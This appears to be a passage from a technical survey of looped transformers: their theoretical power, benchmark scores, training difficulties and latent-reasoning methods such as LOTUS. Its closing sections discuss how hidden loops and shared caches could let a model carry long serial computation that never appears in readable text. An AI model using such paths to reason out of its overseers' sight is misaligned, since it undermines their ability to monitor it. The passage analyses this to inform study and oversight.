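Loops can also imitate written reasoning. Suppose a transformer writes m tokens, one at a time, and the last one is its answer. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model with a similar block can produce the same answer in m loops. They add m blank tokens to the prompt. The first loop changes only the first blank position, the second loop only the second, and so on. Each loop takes the previous position's result, works out which token the original model would have written, and turns that token into a vector for the next loop.

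The theorem assumes that the original model always picks its most likely token, and that the input length n and the number of steps m are fixed in advance. The looped model needs a few extra layers and attention heads, and its vectors must be longer by an amount proportional to log(n + m). Since polynomially many written steps are enough to solve every problem in P, polynomially many loops are too.

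This simulation moves the steps inside the model without reducing their number, so a chain of 1,000 tokens becomes 1,000 loops in sequence. The total work can also increase a lot. With a 1,024-token prompt, ordinary generation processes about 1,000 new positions after reading the prompt, while a looped model that recomputes all 2,024 positions in every loop processes about two million.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, describe a model between these two extremes. It still writes tokens, but it runs its block L times before each one. Each loop performs one step of the computation, so one token records the result of L consecutive steps. With L = 10, a trace of 100,000 tokens shrinks to 10,000, while the number of sequential steps stays the same. The model also has a tenth as much earlier text to read.

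The difficulty is getting earlier results to the right loop. In Zhou and Lu's design, the third loop at one token can read only what earlier tokens had stored on entering their third loops. A step that needed a result from a different loop could not read it. Zhou and Lu avoid this by simulating a machine whose memory consists of queues, where each symbol comes back after a fixed number of steps. If L is 4 and a queue holds 9 symbols, each step reads the symbol written 8 steps earlier, which is two tokens back in the same loop. They choose all the queue lengths so that every read comes from the same loop.

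Zhou and Lu's proof assumes that the stored vectors for the input are already in place when generation begins. They do not count the computation needed to produce these vectors or show that reading a prompt in the normal way would produce them. L also can't grow faster than a chosen root of the memory the computation uses, and the tokens are symbols of the simulated machine instead of words.

They conjecture that the length of a real model's written reasoning may not measure how much serial computation it has done, and that large values of L may be hard to learn because ordinary training would check only every L-th step. The second conjecture is plausible, since small transformers already struggle to learn parity when training skips one or two levels of steps.

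### Where loops need fewer rounds than tokens

Loops save time when many steps can happen at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written reasoning with "latent" reasoning, which stays in the model's vectors. Its latent models include looped transformers and models that feed their final vector back in place of a token. Written reasoning takes about one token per operation, so its length grows with the size of the computation. A latent model can compute all the operations at one level of the computation in a single loop, so the number of loops is proportional to the computation's depth.

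To add 1,024 numbers in pairs, for example, a written chain takes 1,023 steps, but a latent model takes 10.

For this general result, Xu and Sato store the values of all the operations in one long vector and encode the connections between operations in the weights. The vector therefore needs about as many entries as the computation has operations, and the network can be different for each input size. They note that spreading the work over many positions could make the vectors shorter.

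They also prove that, for yes-or-no problems, (log n)ᵏ written tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, while the same number of loops can solve everything in TCᵏ. If these classes differ, loops can solve problems that equally many tokens can't. The limit on tokens arises because a constant-depth circuit can replace each group of log n written tokens. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is 10 and (log₂ n)² is 100, so 100 written tokens form 10 groups of 10 and need only about 10 rounds of such circuits.

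A loop takes more computation than generating a token, since it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take about the same time. Generating a token involves little arithmetic, but the processor has to fetch many stored vectors from memory. A loop does more arithmetic and uses more of the processor's capacity. How closely the times match must depend on the hardware and the length of the text.

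In small experiments, their looped models solved lists of 64 permutations with 6 loops, while models that wrote out steps needed 32 tokens.

### Random choices

Written reasoning can use randomness, an advantage over looped layers that has nothing to do with depth. Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so a chain of thought can include random choices. Looped layers always give the same result for the same input, and chance enters only when the model samples the token that follows.

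Random choices help with approximate counting. Suppose we want to know how many settings of 30 true-or-false variables satisfy a formula such as "(a and b) or (c and not d) or …". A model can write down random settings, check each one, and estimate the total from the share that pass. More careful sampling works even when few settings pass. For formulas of this kind, a randomized polynomial-time method can get within any chosen percentage of the right total, with any chosen probability short of certainty. No deterministic polynomial-time method is known to get that close.

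Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can solve some approximate counting problems that looped layers cannot, even with polynomially many loops. The proof assumes that some suitable counting problem has a fast randomized method but no fast deterministic one. This assumption is doubtful because many complexity theorists believe that every efficient randomized method of this kind has an efficient deterministic replacement, although in many cases nobody has found it.

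The limit is also easy to avoid in practice by including a list of random digits in the prompt, which the loops could use as coin flips. A distilled model might need this if the tree it replaces relied on independent samples, for example to take a majority vote.

### One loop per level of a question tree

A looped model could work through a question tree one level at a time. In the tree with ten subquestions per node and six levels below the root, the longest chain has 13 acts if H asks all of a node's subquestions at once. So 13 loops are enough if one run of the block can carry out an act of H, and if the model's vectors have room for all 1,111,111 nodes.

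Whether looped layers have room for the whole tree depends on how much they must store for each node. If the question is 30 tokens long and each position has a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers, they can hold about two million bits. A yes-or-no answer for every node would just fit, if the model packed the answers perfectly. But if each node's question and answer together took 100 tokens of 17 bits each, there would be room for only about 1,150 nodes, or a tree with three levels below the root.

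If the nodes don't fit, the model could use padding tokens, though the full tree would need nearly 29,000 positions even with perfect packing. Or the model could work through the tree in parts, finishing one three-level subtree, keeping only the answer at the top, and reusing the space for the next. There are 1,000 such subtrees and each takes 7 loops, so with the upper levels the total is about 7,200 loops instead of 13. If the model had room for only one node at a time, it would need a loop for each of the tree's 1,222,222 acts. The number of loops would then depend on the tree's size instead of its depth, as the length of written reasoning does.

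More room doesn't help if H has to wait for each answer before asking the next question. The chain then has 2,222,221 acts, and a looped model that follows it step by step needs that many loops. But when the answers are short and the nodes are simple, balancing the tree can make the number of loops much smaller than the number of levels. For example, evaluating a Boolean formula is in TC1, so with enough padding the number of loops needs to grow only as log n, even if the formula is one long chain.

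The hardest version of the definitions task suits looping well. Each of its 56 definitions depends on the one before, but all the values fit easily in the vectors for the list. A block that resolves one definition per loop would need 56 loops, but no more parameters than it would need for a short chain.

Looping could also let repeated distillation continue for more rounds. Each round of amplification adds a level to the tree, and an ordinary model eventually runs out of layers. Developers of a looped model could add a loop each round, and if H combines answers in the same way at every level, the block might hardly need to change. At one loop per level, though, a model that had learned 100 levels would take about ten times as long to answer as one that had learned 10.

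## Do looped models gain usable depth in practice?

Adding loops to a trained looped model helps a lot up to a point, usually close to the number of loops it had in training. Developers could in theory add one loop for every new level of a question tree, but training has to find a block of layers that makes progress each time it runs.

### Scores at different numbers of loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers predict the next token. The number of loops varied at random during training so that the model would work with many settings. It had these scores on three multiple-choice tests:

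| Loops | Layers in sequence | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 43.5% | 49.1% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 36 | 58.5% | 65.1% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 68 | 64.7% | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 132 | 65.2% | 69.9% | 31.4% |

Going from 16 loops to 32 almost doubles the depth but raises accuracy by at most about half a point. Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy always levels off, though this takes more loops on harder tasks such as school math and programming.

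Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. One has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, the other 2.6 billion in 48, and all the layers run four times. "Thinking" versions also write out their reasoning before they answer. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems:

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking |
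|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

Nearly all the gain comes by the third loop, and scores mostly fall after the fourth. The larger Thinking model loses almost half its accuracy by the eighth. To make a model like this reproduce a deeper tree, developers would therefore have to retrain it with more loops rather than just run it for longer.

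The models learned to spread their computation over four loops, so their very low scores at one loop don't prove that these questions need 96 or more layers. An ordinary model would also fail if someone removed three-quarters of its layers. A fairer comparison is between looped models and ordinary models trained without loops.

### Equal parameters and equal computation

Looped models do well for their number of parameters. Geiping and colleagues trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 2% on GSM8K, compared with 10% for the looped model. The smaller Ouro model scored 82.4% on MATH-500, while Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters, scored 59.6%.

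These comparisons favour looping because looping saves memory but not computation. Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running more than five billion once. Ouro's training data also differed from Qwen3's, and its last stage of pre-training included many worked solutions.

With equal computation, ordinary models have so far been better at predicting text. In *CHASE* (2026), ordinary 24-layer models predicted text better than looped ones, though the looped models stayed competitive on benchmark questions. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that plain looped models improve more slowly than ordinary ones as the computing budget grows. Adding experts to the looped models closed this gap, but ordinary models with experts were better still.

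A likely reason is that looped models have fewer parameters to store facts in. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a model that loops its middle layers eight times has about 31% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width. When Zhu and colleagues had small models memorize invented biographies, the models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

The model from Geiping and colleagues fits this pattern. Training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2 32B, an ordinary model that had also been trained on 800 billion tokens, scored 59.5% on MMLU, while the looped model scored 31.4%. On MATH, the looped model did better, scoring 12.6% to OLMo's 5.7%. The two models were trained on different text, which may explain part of these differences.

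Looping helps most when a task needs little knowledge but many steps. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out intermediate steps. An expression such as "+ × a b c", which means (a × b) + c, is a small question tree with short answers and simple nodes.

| Distinct layers | Loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
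| 3 | 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

Three layers looped four times did far better on the longest expressions than 12 distinct layers. Both networks run 12 layers in sequence, so the advantage can't come from extra depth. Having to reuse the same block seems to make a step-by-step procedure easier to learn.

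### What each loop computes

A block could take one step of a procedure per loop, or learn a faster method such as repeated doubling. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with networks of at most 26 million parameters. Each prompt listed the links in a ring of 16 points in shuffled order, and the network had to find the point a given number of links from a starting point. Training provided no labels for the points in between.

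To find out when the intermediate points appeared, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal vectors. They applied the probes at the position just before the answer. For routes of eight links, most of the networks they examined behaved as follows:

| Layers in the block | Loops | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one link per loop, finished by loop 12 |
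| 4 | 8 | About one link per loop, finished by loop 8 |
| 8 | 4 | Several links per loop, finished in loop 4 |

The eight-layer block covers more links per loop, but a link still takes roughly three or four layers in all three designs. Repeated doubling would be much faster, since the construction by Sanford and colleagues makes eight hops in five layers on a similar task. The networks with 16 loops also didn't take the short way round the ring. They reached a point 12 links ahead by going through all 12, although it was only four links behind the start.

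Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether the networks used these intermediate points. Partway through a run, they replaced the internal vectors near the answer with those from a run on the same ring that had started elsewhere. The network then finished the other run's route and gave that route's answer. In two of three networks, this always happened when the swap came after the second loop or later.

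A four-layer block looped eight times learned the task more easily than an ordinary 32-layer network with eight times as many parameters. At one learning rate (the size of each weight update), the looped block succeeded in all five training runs, while the ordinary network failed in all five. At a lower rate, the ordinary network succeeded in four runs out of five, so it had enough layers for the task, and looping mainly made the solution easier to find.

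Looped and ordinary networks both struggled with longer routes. On a ring of 32 points, the best looped network followed six links, while two other looped networks and all the ordinary ones followed at most one. Even with 32 layers in sequence, looping gave far less usable depth than the architecture allows.

We also can't assume that large language models use their loops this way, because these small networks were trained on a task with a correct intermediate result at every step. According to Sesodia and colleagues, Lu and others found little evidence of a similar chain in Geiping and colleagues' model, which was trained on general text.

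### Why loops are hard to train

Next-token prediction normally scores only the output of the last loop, so the model has to learn what the earlier loops should do without targets for them. Geiping and colleagues saved memory by backpropagating through only the last eight loops. In a run of 32 loops, the first 24 therefore get no direct error signal.

Looping a block also magnifies small changes. If each pass makes a change 1.5 times as large, four loops multiply it by about 5 and eight by about 26. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, but the loss kept jumping, so they cut the number to four. Geiping and colleagues needed extra normalization to train their looped model at scale.

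*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) lets the number of loops vary. An ordinary transformer proposes an output vector, and a usually smaller looped network refines it until the vector hardly changes. Training uses only this final state to correct the weights, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops. The largest model, with 770 million parameters, beat an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much text. The method also used up to 31% less training computation than the stable looped models of *Parcae* (2026).

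During training, the transformer's first proposal moved closer to the refined result, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the loop with little loss. The model had in effect distilled its own loop into a single pass. This is encouraging for distillation, but it also suggests that the loop was not doing a long serial computation, since a fixed number of layers could produce nearly the same output.

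Looping the layers of an ordinary model after training doesn't add much depth either. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the middle layers usually made such models worse. Replacing one pass through those layers with several smaller steps produced small gains, up to 2.64 percentage points. The smaller steps are designed to reach the same result as the single pass, so they refine the existing computation without extending it.

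Another problem is deciding when to stop looping. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro a gate that estimates after each loop whether to continue. Later loops had lower errors, so training shifted the gate towards them, which gave them more training and lowered their errors further. The researchers had to prevent the gate from always selecting the last loop as a result. In a separate stage, they trained the gate to stop when another loop barely improved the prediction. On MMLU, this gave about 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% for always using four.

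This rule could fail on serial problems, where a model's answer may not improve until the end. After following seven of eight links, a network that has computed only the current point may predict the final one no better than it did after the first link. Training would then bias the gate toward stopping too early.

Geiping and colleagues used a simpler rule, which stops when another loop hardly changes the predicted next token. Their model took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high school math. The moral questions are unlikely to need more serial steps than the math. The rule probably measures how quickly a prediction settles, and a model can settle quickly on a wrong answer.

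### Replacing written reasoning

A looped model reruns its layers at the same positions, but a model can also pass its internal vectors to new positions. In Coconut (Hao et al.), the final vector at one position becomes the input at the next, where an ordinary model would read back its latest token. This method, called continuous chain of thought, avoids reducing each step to a single token.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) explains that Coconut gradually replaces written steps with vectors during training but checks only the final answer. Later methods added training targets for the hidden steps. They matched written reasoning in small models but fell behind it in larger ones.

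Fan and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, adds 150 blank positions after the question, divided into six blocks, and runs the whole model over them six times. (For GPT-2 the blocks are smaller.) Training pushes each block towards the tokens of one written step. The table compares scores on GSM8K, with CODI + SIM-CoT as the best earlier method in their main comparison:

| Model | Immediate answer | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
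|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

The largest model still scored 63.3% when trained without the written steps as targets, so loops and blank positions account for most of the improvement over answering immediately, and the targets account for most of the rest.

The result covers only short chains, because about 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, no more than one for each of the model's six loops. Running a seventh loop lowered the score slightly, to 69.3%.

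On programming problems, a model with just two loops matched one trained on written reasoning in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026). But the model trained on written reasoning scored 63.2% and one trained only on answers scored 62.7%, so the loops had only a small gain to reproduce. In a simpler version of the method, the model scored 62.9% with one loop and 61.7% with eight.

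### Time and readability

Loops have to run one after another, as tokens do, so looping saves time only if one loop replaces several tokens.

LOTUS achieves this partly because written language is a slow way to record a calculation. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote its steps as bare equations, its reasoning took 339 milliseconds per problem, compared with 133 for LOTUS. When it wrote full sentences, its reasoning took 964 milliseconds, compared with 141 for LOTUS, with almost equal accuracy. The saving would be smaller for a chain of 1,000 definitions in which each value takes one token to write.

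A model that both loops and writes out its reasoning uses extra compute for both. Ouro Thinking runs through all its layers four times for every token it writes.

Hidden steps are also harder to check than written ones. When Fan and colleagues passed LOTUS's vectors through the model's output layer, the most likely token matched the worked solution 71% of the time. So people can read much of what LOTUS computes, but only because training pushed its vectors towards written steps. Training on answers alone does nothing to keep a model's vectors readable.

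Written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's intermediate states agree more closely with its final answers than written reasoning does, but a reader can't tell from this agreement which steps led to the answer.

### How a shared cache adds hidden depth

When a language model generates text, it caches the attention vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A looped model normally keeps a separate cache for each loop. With separate caches, as in an ordinary transformer, a result can return to earlier layers only through a written token, so the hidden chain doesn't grow with the text.

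Four caches take four times as much memory as one. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried keeping a single cache while the smaller Ouro model wrote its answers:

| Cache | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| Last loop only | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| Average of the four | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| First loop only | 18.7% | 8.4% |

Keeping only the last loop's cache reduces accuracy only slightly and lets information return to earlier loops. The first loop at a new token can read what the fourth loop stored at the previous token. The model can work on that result for three more loops and store a new result for the next token. With 24 layers in the block, each token can add 72 layers to the chain of serial computation, or 72,000 layers over 1,000 tokens. None of this computation has to appear in the text.

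Geiping and colleagues also reuse cache space. If the cache has room for 16 loops, the 17th overwrites the first, so the first loop at the next token reads results from the 17th. This opens the same kind of path, so even meaningless pause tokens, which add no serial depth to an ordinary transformer, could extend the chain.

Neither team trained its model with a shared cache, so there is no evidence that these models learned to use the path. Teaching a model to use it would be slow because each token would have to wait for the previous one to finish its loops, whereas ordinary training processes all the tokens in a text at once. A distilled model that learned this might follow a chain of thousands of steps without writing them down, but it would still have to generate tokens one at a time.
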